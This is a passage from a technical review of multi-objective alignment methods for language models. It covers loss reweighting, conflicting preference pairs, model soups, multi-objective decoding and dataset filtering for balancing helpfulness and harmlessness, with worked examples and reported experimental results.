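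For this reason, the right weight is also larger than the usual one. If one class is τ times as common as the other, the weight on the rare class in Wang and colleagues' theorem is about τ³, or 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. With suitable cluster sizes and distances, the test error then goes to zero, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above one in eight. On two image datasets, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy when the networks fitted all the training data. In practice, Wang and colleagues used smaller powers of τ, 1.5 and 2, because larger ones made training unstable.

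Even when a weight keeps its effect, the effective sample size of the 20 joint examples is as small as before.

### Recent tests on language models

Weights change the results of ordinary language-model fine-tuning. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, taught Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B facts about housing law. In the training texts, legal citations accounted for 81% of the loss and the yes-or-no answers only 5%. They reweighted the loss to give the answers, citations and surrounding prose more equal shares, and trained for three epochs. On Qwen, the score for ranking "yes" cases above "no" cases, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.652 to between 0.760 and 0.769. Llama improved by a similar amount.

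The weights also affected behaviour that the data didn't mention. Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.5% to 81.0%. With equal weight on the reasoning and the final answer, the rate was 85.7%, and mathematical accuracy was almost unchanged. Even more weight on the final answer raised the rate to 89.2% but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with unweighted training. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 7.3% to 11.3%.

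Other experiments support this. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that adaptive group weights lowered Llama-3.3-70B's validation loss on all nine groups in its data, in one case from 0.496 to 0.247. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B learned mathematics much better with weights on whole answers than on single tokens.

These results don't contradict the theory, which describes what a model converges to after long training. Three epochs may be closer to the 10-step row of the regression table than to the 1,000-step row. To test this directly, one could train the same language model under several weightings until it fits the data almost perfectly, then keep training, as Byrd and Lipton did with BERT.

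### Contradictions and short training runs

Zhai and colleagues' argument requires linearly independent inputs, so it doesn't apply when the same input appears with opposite labels. Suppose x₁ appears twice, labelled 1 with weight w and −1 with weight 1 − w. No model can fit both labels, and the best prediction is 2w − 1. At w = 0.9, the prediction is 0.8, regardless of training time or model size.

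A conflicting preference pair works the same way. Its DPO loss has a minimum at σ(z) = w, so the weight keeps its effect. Byrd and Lipton's flipped labels differ because each wrong label was attached to its own image, so the network could memorise it.

A model can fit a pair on which all the objectives agree. The pair's weighted DPO loss, −v log σ(z), keeps falling as z grows, for any positive weight v. The strength β of the penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't create a minimum, because it only changes how far the probabilities must move to reach a given z. On a dataset with both agreeing and contradictory pairs, the weights would therefore keep their effect on the contradictory pairs but could lose it on the rare pairs that favour a joint answer.

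Stopping after a few epochs avoids the fading but not the risk of memorisation. If the steps are small, training for three epochs at a weight of 499 affects the model about as much as showing it each joint example 1,497 times at a weight of 1. The model may well memorise those 20 answers before it has fitted the rest of the data.

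## Whether joint behaviour can be learned from separate examples

Reweighting cannot add C, the careful and useful answer, to a dataset that lacks it, but a network might still produce C by combining what it has learned from other answers. Learning theory gives precise conditions under which knowing the best model for each task is enough to find a good compromise between the tasks. For language models, much of the evidence comes from methods that combine *specialists*, models each trained on a single objective.

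### When the best model for each task is enough

Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, study prediction tasks that a single model has to handle together. Each task alone has a solution in a simple class of models, H, but a good compromise may exist only in a larger class, G. The learner has some labelled examples, along with unlabelled inputs that are easier to obtain. They examine how many labels the learner needs to come close to the best compromise in G for every set of weights on the tasks.

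For zero-one loss, which counts wrong classifications, the number of labels is at least a constant times

$$\frac{K\,d_G}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here K is the number of tasks, and ε is how far the model's weighted error may exceed the lowest weighted error achievable by a model in G. The VC dimension d_G measures the complexity of G. It is the largest number of inputs that models in G can classify in every possible way. With two tasks, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of 0.05, the expression comes to 800,000.

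The bound holds even if the learner already knows the best classifier for each task and exactly how often each input occurs, which amounts to unlimited unlabelled data. In the worst case, ordinary training without this knowledge needs about as many labels as training with it.

Wegel and colleagues explain the result with two biased coins and a single guess, heads or tails, that must be used for both. Suppose the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 40%. The best separate guesses are heads and tails, and the better shared guess is heads, which is wrong 35% of the time on average. If the coins instead land heads 60% and 10% of the time, the best separate guesses are the same, but the better shared guess is tails. Knowing the best guess for each coin is therefore not enough to find the better shared guess, and the learner needs more labels to find out how biased the coins are.

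#### Why the loss makes a difference

Squared error and cross-entropy avoid this problem because the best prediction under either is the average label, which for a coin is the probability of heads itself. Both are *Bregman losses*, which have the form

$$\ell(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle$$

for some strictly convex function φ. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. For any Bregman loss, the expected loss of a model g on one task splits into two parts:

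$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,g(X))]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f^*(X))]+\mathbb{E}[\ell(f^*(X),g(X))]$$

where f* is the best model for that task. The first part is noise that no model can remove. The second doesn't involve the labels, so a learner who knows f* can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. For the first pair of coins, a shared prediction y has an excess squared error of (y − 0.9)² on one coin and (y − 0.4)² on the other. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.65, and finding it takes no further coin tosses.

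Wegel and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that uses *pseudo-labels*, which are a model's predictions treated as labels:

1. For each task, fit a simple model from H to that task's labelled examples.
2. Run each task's model on that task's unlabelled inputs, and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. For each set of weights, train a model from G to minimise the weighted combination of the tasks' losses on the pseudo-labels.

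Only the first step needs labels, so their number depends on d_H, the complexity of the simple class, and not on d_G. The general guarantee requires on the order of K·d_H/ε⁴ labels and K·d_G/ε² unlabelled inputs. With stronger assumptions, including a convex G and linear weights on the tasks, the number of labels falls to K·d_H/ε.

Ignoring constants, the general guarantee improves on K·d_G/ε² only if G is more than 1/ε² times as complex as H, which is 400 times when ε is 0.05. The stronger guarantee doesn't have this limitation. If d_H is 10 in the earlier example, K·d_H/ε is only 400, compared with 800,000 for zero-one loss.

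The unlabelled inputs show how often each input occurs in each task, which tells the model which task to favour there. With squared error, two tasks and equal weights, the best unrestricted compromise is

$$g(x)=s(x)\,f_1^*(x)+\big(1-s(x)\big)\,f_2^*(x),\qquad s(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the inputs in the two tasks, so s(x) is the first task's share of the inputs at x. In one experiment, the best prediction for each task was a constant, but the densities rose and fell in waves, so the best compromise was a wavy curve. Given 4,096 unlabelled inputs per task, pseudo-labelling found a good compromise from a small number of labels. Training directly on labelled data needed thousands of labels to do as well.

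With zero-one loss, the same algorithm can settle on a compromise that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, however much data it gets. In the coin example, the pseudo-labels are heads for one coin and tails for the other whichever shared guess is better, so the algorithm can't tell which guess to choose. Training directly on the real labels finds the best compromise in that case.

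### What changes when the output is text

A prediction of 0.65 is a sensible compromise between 0.9 and 0.4, but two texts can't be averaged that way. A language model can instead average the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on helpful answers and harmless answers, with weight w on the cross-entropy loss for the helpful data and 1 − w on the loss for the harmless data. On the medicine prompt, the helpful answer is always A (the full figures) and the harmless answer is always B (the refusal). If the prompt is equally common in both datasets, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability w, B with probability 1 − w, and never gives C.

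Pseudo-labelling could find this model with few labels, but the model is again the coin toss. The coin toss minimises cross-entropy on these data, and more unlabelled prompts wouldn't change that.

Unlabelled prompts can help with the separate problem of deciding which behaviour suits which prompt. If dangerous requests occur mostly in the harmless data and everyday requests mostly in the helpful data, the best compromise is to refuse dangerous requests and answer everyday ones. This doesn't help with a prompt for which neither A nor B is good enough.

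The theory may be more useful for scoring answers than for writing them. Suppose one group of people rates C for helpfulness and another rates it for harmlessness. Two reward models, each trained on one group's ratings, can both give C about 0.9, although nobody has judged it on both objectives. The labels can therefore come from separate sources. But both groups still need to see answers like C unless the reward models extrapolate correctly, and the language model still has to learn to write such answers. Wegel and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

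### Averaging the models' parameters

One way to combine specialists is to average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start several copies of the same pretrained model, train each by reinforcement learning on a different reward, and then compute

$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

where θᵢ holds the parameters of specialist i and the λᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. The developer can choose the λᵢ after training, so two training runs are enough to produce a whole range of trade-offs.

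Nothing guarantees that the average of two neural networks will work. Rame and colleagues adopt two working hypotheses, the first of which is that, for every reward k,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities λᵢ, so the hypothesis is that the merged model does at least as well as this random choice. The second hypothesis is that the merged models cover the Pareto front, which Rame and colleagues define relative to what fine-tuning with the same procedure can reach.

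The first hypothesis held in the experiments on text, images and simulated walking. With LLaMA-7B, the merged models beat the coin toss on summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and assistant conversations, and came close to models trained directly on weighted rewards. One measure was the area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. For merging and direct training respectively, it was 0.367 and 0.340 on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

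Some merged models did more than trade one reward for another. Rame and colleagues trained two image generators on different models of aesthetic taste. Mixing 10% or 20% of the second generator into the first produced a model that beat the first on both scores, including the one the first was trained on. They also cite earlier work in which averaging an English summariser with an English-to-French translator produced a model that could summarise in French. C would require this kind of combination, in which each parent model contributes a different skill to the same text.

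In another task, the model had to locate objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large ones. Rame and colleagues chose this task because improving on all three sizes at once is difficult. They trained one model for each size, and training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. Merging the three models with equal weights only brought performance back to that of the starting model, and training directly on a mixture of the rewards did about as well.

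#### Why the changes can cancel

The same cancellation can happen with preference pairs. A *DPO soup* averages models trained separately with DPO, one for each objective. Suppose the only pair for the medicine prompt compares A with B, and the model has one logit per answer. Training for helpfulness raises A's logit by t and lowers B's by t, while training for harmlessness does the opposite. Neither changes C's logit. If both models are trained by the same amount, averaging them equally restores the reference model exactly, so C's probability is still one in 10,000.

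In a larger network trained only on conflicting pairs, the first training steps still move the two specialists in exactly opposite directions. On pairs where the objectives agree, both specialists move in the same direction, and their average keeps what they have learned.

Li and colleagues trained DPO soups on data with up to 90% conflicting pairs. At 90%, the Pareto front came close to the starting model's performance. They attribute this to contradictory training targets, but each specialist trains on only one objective's labels, so its targets don't contradict each other. A better explanation seems to be that the specialists' opposing updates cancel when they are averaged, at least when the averaging weights are balanced.

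Parameter averaging can also fail because networks with different parameters can behave identically. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best model for a weighted reward need not be an average of the specialists' parameters. For example, flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the layer's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original with the flipped version destroys that behaviour. Specialists that start from the same model and change little are unlikely to differ in this way, which may be why averaging them works as well as it does.

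### Multiplying the models' probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose combining the specialists' outputs instead. Their method, multi-objective decoding or MOD, multiplies the probabilities that the specialists give to each answer, after raising them to the power of their weights:

$$\pi_w(y)\ \propto\ \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

Suppose each specialist is the exact solution for its own reward under the usual penalty, so that πᵢ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Because the weights add up to one, the product becomes

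$$\prod_i\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\right]^{w_i}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(y)\right)$$

MOD produces the best policy for the weighted reward without training on that reward, and the user can change the weights at any time.

The next table applies MOD to the medicine prompt at β = 0.1 with equal weights.

| Model | A: full figures | B: refusal | C: careful answer |
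|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.995% | 49.995% | 0.01% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.007% |
| Harmlessness specialist | 0.005% | 99.99% | 0.007% |
| Coin toss between specialists | 49.996% | 49.996% | 0.007% |
| MOD | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.54% |

MOD gives C 54 times as often as the reference model does, even though each specialist gives C less often than the reference model. A response can score high in the product only if both specialists give it some probability. The harmlessness specialist almost rules out A and the helpfulness specialist almost rules out B, but neither makes C much less likely than it was under the reference model.

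At β = 0.043, each of the two specialists produces C, the careful answer, only about once in 50,000 answers, but MOD, which combines them, produces it about half the time.

Shi and colleagues' practical version chooses one token, a short piece of text, at a time. At each step it multiplies each specialist's logits by that specialist's weight, adds the results for each token, and picks the token with the highest total. If the same rule chose among whole answers, it would always choose C when β is below about 0.047 and never when β is above that. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may give worse results than choosing whole answers.

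#### When C cannot gain

MOD raises C's probability relative to A and B only if the specialists' training has, on a weighted average, favoured C over both. The exact specialists in the table meet this condition because their rewards include C's score of 0.9 on each objective. Specialists trained by DPO only on A and B do not meet it. In the model with one logit per answer, their changes cancel in the product, as they do in a soup, and MOD returns the coin toss.

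A zero is also fatal. If even one specialist with a positive weight gives C a probability of zero, so does the product.

The problem also arises when specialists are trained without a penalty. Shi and colleagues describe two rewards and four answers. The first answer scores 1 and −1 on the two rewards, the second scores −1 and 1, the third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, one specialist always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second. They would do the same if the scores of the third and fourth answers were swapped, so no method that uses only the specialists and the reference model can identify the better compromise. On the medicine prompt, such a method could not distinguish C from D, the answer that sounds careful but gets the dose wrong.

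With a suitable penalty, every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and in theory those probabilities preserve information about its reward. But the method then depends on the specialists assigning accurate probabilities to answers they almost never give. If each specialist at β = 0.043 gave C a tenth of the probability it should, C's share under MOD would fall from about 50% to about 10%.

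Shi and colleagues bound the loss from such errors. If every specialist's log-probabilities are within L of the correct values, the penalised reward falls short of its maximum by at most 2e^C·L, where this C limits how far the specialists have moved from the reference model. On the medicine prompt at β = 0.1, C would have to be at least 4.3. A 1% error in the probabilities would then allow a shortfall of about 1.5, which is more than the range of the reward, so the bound guarantees very little here.

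### What the combined models achieved

Shi and colleagues trained specialists from Llama-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, MOD achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than rewarded soups. It also outperformed rewarded soups on each pair of objectives. Direct training on the weighted rewards balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did, but it needs a new training run for every set of weights. On BeaverTails, MOD generally outperformed rewarded soups and did slightly worse than MODPO, the DPO method that uses reward differences as a margin.

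MOD can combine models of different sizes if they split text into tokens the same way. Shi and colleagues used it to combine a 7-billion-parameter model trained for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. The table lists the models' weights in that order.

| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Code |
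|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD: 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| MOD: 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| MOD: 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

All three combinations beat every specialist at reasoning, and the one that gave the most weight to the code model also beat that model at code. Choosing between specialists at random could not have done that, since its average score on any test is never higher than the best specialist's. But the combination with equal weights had the worst code score in the table. Each test also measures only one ability, so a model can score well on both code and toxicity without being tested on a request that needs useful code and a safety judgement in the same answer.

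Newer experiments still favour MOD over soups. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested MOD on BeaverTails and HelpSteer with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, using DPO specialists. It achieved a better Pareto front than DPO soups, MODPO and the weighted sum of DPO losses on both datasets, and they went on to use it to generate training data. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on BeaverTails suggests another weakness of merging. MAESTRO kept sampling answers and scoring them on both objectives during training, while a soup only combines what its specialists have already learned.

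A higher average reward on two objectives doesn't show that a combined model learned to write a kind of answer that was missing from its training. The specialists started from models that could probably write some careful answers already, so the higher reward may come from those answers becoming more common.

### Training on a narrow range of trade-offs

A more direct test is to leave some trade-offs out of the training data and then ask for them. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, did this with a simulated running robot whose objectives were speed and saving energy. They trained policies on 50,000 recorded runs by other agents. Each run included the weights its agent had given the two objectives, and the new policies took the desired weights as an input.

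The datasets differed in how widely they spread the weights. In the broad dataset, the weights were uniform over the achievable range. In the clustered dataset, most were near the middle, but some reached the extremes. In the narrow dataset, the sampling formula kept each objective's weight between one third and two thirds. The policies were then tested on 501 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1.

The table gives the hypervolume in millions (higher is better) for the agents that produced the data and for two policy designs. The first design uses a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, and the second uses a simpler network. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the recorded runs imperfect by randomly altering many of the agents' actions.

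| Weights in the data | Original agents | Transformer policy | Simpler policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.77 |
| Clustered | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.77 |
| Narrow | 4.21 | 4.86 | 4.80 |

Moving from broad data to narrow data, which left out the extremes, lowered the transformer policy's hypervolume by 15% and the simpler policy's by 17%. Clustering barely lowered hypervolume, so sparse coverage of the extremes was enough in this task.

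With narrow data, both policies still had a hypervolume about 15% higher than that of the agents they had learned from, whose own hypervolume fell by 26%. Some of that gain may come from generalising to new weights, and some from smoothing out the agents' random errors. Hypervolume measures the whole front, so these figures don't isolate the loss at the unseen weights.

Zhu and colleagues faced a version of the medicine problem when they chose target returns for their policies, which take a target for each objective as well as the objectives' weights. They fitted a linear regression that predicts an attainable set of returns from the weights. Setting each target to the highest return in the data pushed the policy outside its training data, because the objectives conflict and no run had achieved the maximum on all of them at once.

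The narrow dataset is also the reverse of the medicine prompt. It contains only the balanced behaviour, whereas a developer with only A and B has just the extremes. Generalising in one direction may be easier than in the other, and this experiment can't show which.

A closer test would train only on weights near 0 and 1, then ask for an even balance and compare the result with switching at random between the two extremes. The equivalent test for a language model would remove every careful answer on a set of topics, train on the remaining full answers and refusals, and count how often the model writes a careful answer on those topics. That count would need to be compared with the model's count before training, since pretraining may already have taught it to write careful answers.

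## Selecting existing examples and collecting the missing ones

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model to combine the full figures and the refusal into a careful and useful answer can change the training data instead. The easiest change is to select from existing examples, and conflicting pairs are the obvious ones to drop. Researchers disagree about whether dropping them helps.

### Three experiments on conflicting pairs

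Li and colleagues drew subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The subsets came from BeaverTails, where the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, and HelpSteer, where they were correctness and verbosity. They trained Alpaca-7B on each subset with DPO soups and with MODPO. The Pareto front fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, and it fell further for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. A stronger model, LLaMA-2-7B, showed the same pattern on BeaverTails with DPO soups.

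Because the subsets were the same size, raising the share of conflicting pairs also removed pairs on which the objectives agreed. The 90% subset had only a tenth as many agreeing pairs as the 0% subset. If the updates from conflicting pairs largely cancel, the model learns mainly from the agreeing ones, and having fewer of them could explain much of the fall. A cleaner test would hold the number of agreeing pairs fixed and add conflicting pairs.

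Li and colleagues don't recommend simply discarding the conflicting pairs. There are too many of them, and the low-conflict subsets gave a narrower range of trade-offs.

Xu and colleagues tested a filter that sorts preference pairs into reward-consistent and reward-inconsistent ones. They first trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness, then trained it with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 instead, but the scores match the paper's other UltraFeedback results.) The harmlessness-trained model also supplied the harmlessness scores used to sort the pairs.

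| Pairs used in the second stage | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Reward-consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Training on only the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but raised helpfulness by just 7 points, compared with 36 for the full dataset. The average of the two rates was 67.2 with the consistent pairs and 64.4 with all pairs. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller number of examples limited the gain in helpfulness. Training on a random subset of the same size would have tested this and shown how much harmlessness a model keeps simply because it trains on less data.

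The second stage used only the helpfulness labels, so when the more helpful answer in a pair was also the more harmful one, no harmlessness loss offset the training toward that answer. A filter should help most in this setting.

The two rates also come from different prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers to harmful requests, while GPT-4o compared the answers to general instructions with an earlier model's. A model could therefore do well on both by refusing the harmful requests and following the general instructions, without writing an answer like C.

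Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion about filtering. Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which pairs to label and on which objective. They compared it with a version that excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget on non-conflicting ones. Excluding conflicts lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B.

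The evidence from the other two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, is weak because the simulated labels contained little information. Reward models replaced human annotators, and the first answer in a pair was labelled as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two raw scores. Most scores on these datasets lie between 0 and 1. In one HelpSteer pair, the answers scored 0.637 and 0.617 for helpfulness, so the label would favour the higher-scoring one only 50.5% of the time. Six of the nine results depend on such labels.

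#### Why the results might differ

| | Varying the conflict share | Filtering by consistency | OGC-DPO without conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used in training | Both objectives on every pair | Helpfulness only | One objective per label bought |
| Source of the pairs | Public datasets | A public dataset | The model being trained |
| Replacement for conflicting pairs | Agreeing pairs | None | Agreeing pairs |
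| Training method | DPO soups or MODPO | DPO | DPO losses combined with RACO's clipping |
| Budget | Equal numbers of pairs | Whatever passed the filter | 1,800 labels |
| Measure | Pareto front | Safety classifier and GPT-4o | Scores from the labelling reward models |

Any of these differences could matter. In Li and colleagues' subsets, every conflicting pair had two opposing labels. OGC-DPO can collect just one of the two, leaving no opposing label to cancel it. It also selects the pairs predicted to change the model most, whereas a conflicting pair in a public dataset may be trivial. The training methods differ in how they handle conflict, too. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so none of the explanations is established.

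#### What the consistency lemma proves

Xu and colleagues support their filter with a lemma about methods such as MODPO, which follows the labels for one objective and uses the rewards for the other as a margin. Suppose the labels are for helpfulness and have weight w. Let m be the harmlessness reward of the answer labelled more helpful, minus that of the other answer. For one pair, the gradient of the MODPO loss is

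$$-\frac{1}{w}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{(1-w)\,m-\Delta}{w}\right)\nabla\Delta$$

where Δ is the usual DPO gap, which starts at zero. With equal weights, the σ factor is therefore σ(m) at the start. It is 0.5 if the two answers are equally harmless, 0.73 if the more helpful one is also more harmless by 1, and 0.27 if it is less harmless by 1.

The lemma counts a pair as conflicting if the harmlessness term makes this gradient smaller. That happens exactly when m is negative, so the lemma nearly restates the definition of reward consistency. Even on an inconsistent pair, the update moves towards the more helpful answer, but by a smaller amount. The gradient on one pair can't guarantee improvement on every objective for new prompts, although Xu and colleagues present consistency as ensuring improvement on every objective in their abstract.

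### Conflicting pairs that contain a good answer

A strict filter would discard every pair from the medicine prompt. Losing the pairs that compare A with B may not matter, but the filter would also discard the few pairs that contain C.

In a real case from Vu and colleagues, a user asked how to make a phishing website more effective. One answer refused but offered guidance on collecting user data legitimately, and it scored 11.81 for helpfulness and 12.31 for harmlessness. A bare refusal scored −5.06 and 18.50. The first answer was 16.87 points higher on helpfulness but 6.19 lower on harmlessness, so the pair conflicts and a filter would drop it.

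One of Xu and colleagues' examples has the same problem. The question was whether siblings should be allowed to marry. An answer of no with an explanation of the genetic risks scored 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while an answer that was little more than a no scored 0.4 and 1.0. Their rule excludes this pair, although the first answer is the kind they want the model to learn.

Other conflicts contain nothing worth learning. Another of Vu and colleagues' pairs consists of two nearly identical refusals to give out a senator's home address. One scored 0.25 higher on helpfulness, and the other scored 2.69 higher on harmlessness. A filter that uses only which answer scores higher on each objective treats this pair and the phishing pair alike.

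The size of the disagreement may therefore be a better guide. Xu and colleagues built a set of consistent pairs from newly sampled answers, then added original pairs in which the preferred answer lost by less than one point. With 10% of these pairs, the helpful win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. With 20%, the helpful rate reached 74.3% but the harmless rate fell to 75.0%, with most of that drop coming from the second 10%.

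Requiring the preferred answer to meet an absolute standard comes closer to testing whether an example satisfies the objectives together. Xu and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model by keeping only pairs whose preferred answer scored above 0.5. Helpfulness rose by 0.6 points and harmlessness fell by 1.7, so the standard made little difference in that test.

Filtering also gets harder with more objectives, so a developer can require agreement only on the most important ones. When Xu and colleagues trained for truthfulness after harmlessness and helpfulness, they tried dropping the requirement that pairs also agree on helpfulness. The harmless rate rose from 62.1% to 72.3%, the helpful win rate fell from 76.1% to 72.9%, and truthfulness did not change.

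Vu and colleagues also cite an ICLR 2026 paper in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues select a subset of an existing dataset based on how much the preferences for different aspects of an answer diverge.

### Selecting answers near the front

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects single answers instead of pairs and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The method scores every answer in the dataset on each objective and keeps the Pareto optimal ones. If there are too few, it repeats the selection on the remaining answers and adds the results to those it already has. With 11 sets of weights, it stops once it has at least 550 answers.

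For each set of weights, they then take the 100 answers whose scores are closest to a line. If scores run from 0 to 1, the line starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through the point whose coordinates are the weights. With equal weights, the two scores are equal everywhere on the line. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first score falls short of 1 by a quarter as much as the second.

On the medicine prompt with equal weights, C is exactly on the line, while A and B are both 0.71 away. If 20 answers in a set of 10,000 scored like C and the rest like A or B, the 100 answers nearest the line would include all 20. Their share of the training data would rise from 0.2% to 20%. There would still be only 20, and the model would train on each one about 16 times in 200 steps. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and add a second stage of training on answers that the fine-tuned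 models generate.

The method also compares answers to different prompts on the same scale. A good soup recipe can be both very helpful and harmless, so it may rank ahead of any careful answer about medicines. A developer could end up with 100 examples that satisfy both objectives well, but none on the prompts where the objectives conflict. Selecting examples separately within each kind of prompt would avoid this.

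Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's conversations and compared the result with five other methods. They counted an answer as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed answers (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0 | 56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 41.9 | 132 |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14.0 | 514 |
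| Reinforcement learning on weighted rewards | 0.378 | 35.4 | 2,273 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.361 | 31.3 | 924 |
| MOD | 0.355 | 49.7 | 924 |

Rewards-in-Context is a fine-tuning method that puts the desired scores in the prompt. The lead over all these methods is hard to interpret because four of the five collapsed more often than the untrained Llama model, which collapsed 18.6% of the time. This suggests training problems that better settings might fix.

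Fine-tuning on a large dataset ranked by weighted reward produced 35.7% collapsed answers, compared with 6.7% when using only the top 100 examples by the same ranking. Selecting examples with the method's own rule instead lowered this only to 6.1%, so most of the improvement came from using a small, high-scoring set. The selection rule mattered more for the range of trade-offs, because ranking by weighted reward tended to pick many of the same answers for different weights.

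### How instructions can leave out joint examples

Selecting from existing examples doesn't help if the right answers were never recorded. This can happen when conversations for helpfulness and harm are collected in separate sets, as in Anthropic's 2022 data.

Suppose the medicine prompt had come up in both sets. A worker comparing A with C for helpfulness would pick A, which is 0.1 more helpful. A worker looking for harm who compared B with C would pick C, because it is slightly more harmful than a refusal, so training for harmlessness would favor B. C would lose both comparisons, even though it is the best answer overall.

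If the workers compared C with A for harm or with B for helpfulness, they would judge C less harmful than A or more helpful than B. But the harmful conversations continued from the more harmful reply, so after a comparison with A, the next turn would still follow A. The set would therefore contain few conversations that improved after a careful answer.

Later projects changed the procedure. BeaverTails' crowdworkers judged the same answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can at least search the data for answers that satisfy both. OpenAI's safe-completion training directly included careful answers.

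### Finding the missing combinations

Before collecting more data, a developer needs to know what is missing. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a method for finding this in tables of categories, such as records of people by age, sex and race. The method also works for answers if a developer scores each one as good (1) or not (0) on each objective.

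A *pattern* fixes the values of some categories and leaves the others open, marked X. If the objectives are helpful, harmless and concise, the pattern 11X matches every answer that is helpful and harmless, concise or not. A pattern is *uncovered* if fewer than a chosen number of examples match it. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if replacing any one of its fixed values with X gives a covered pattern. Listing only the maximal uncovered patterns avoids reporting the same gap many times.

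Suppose a set of 10,000 answers has these counts, and the threshold is 30.

| Helpful | Harmless | Concise | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 580 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each pair of objectives has enough examples, with 408 answers that are helpful and harmless, 3,008 that are helpful and concise, and 3,508 that are harmless and concise. But only 8 answers do well on all three, so 111 is a maximal uncovered pattern and the developer needs 22 more such answers. The other maximal uncovered pattern is 000, which a developer could reasonably ignore.

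Asudeh and colleagues leave that judgement to a human expert, who also rules out impossible combinations. Under BeaverTails' definition of helpfulness, for example, no answer to a request to synthesise methamphetamine could be both helpful and harmless. The categories should therefore include the kind of prompt. Otherwise, hundreds of good answers to easy questions could hide the absence of careful answers about medicines.

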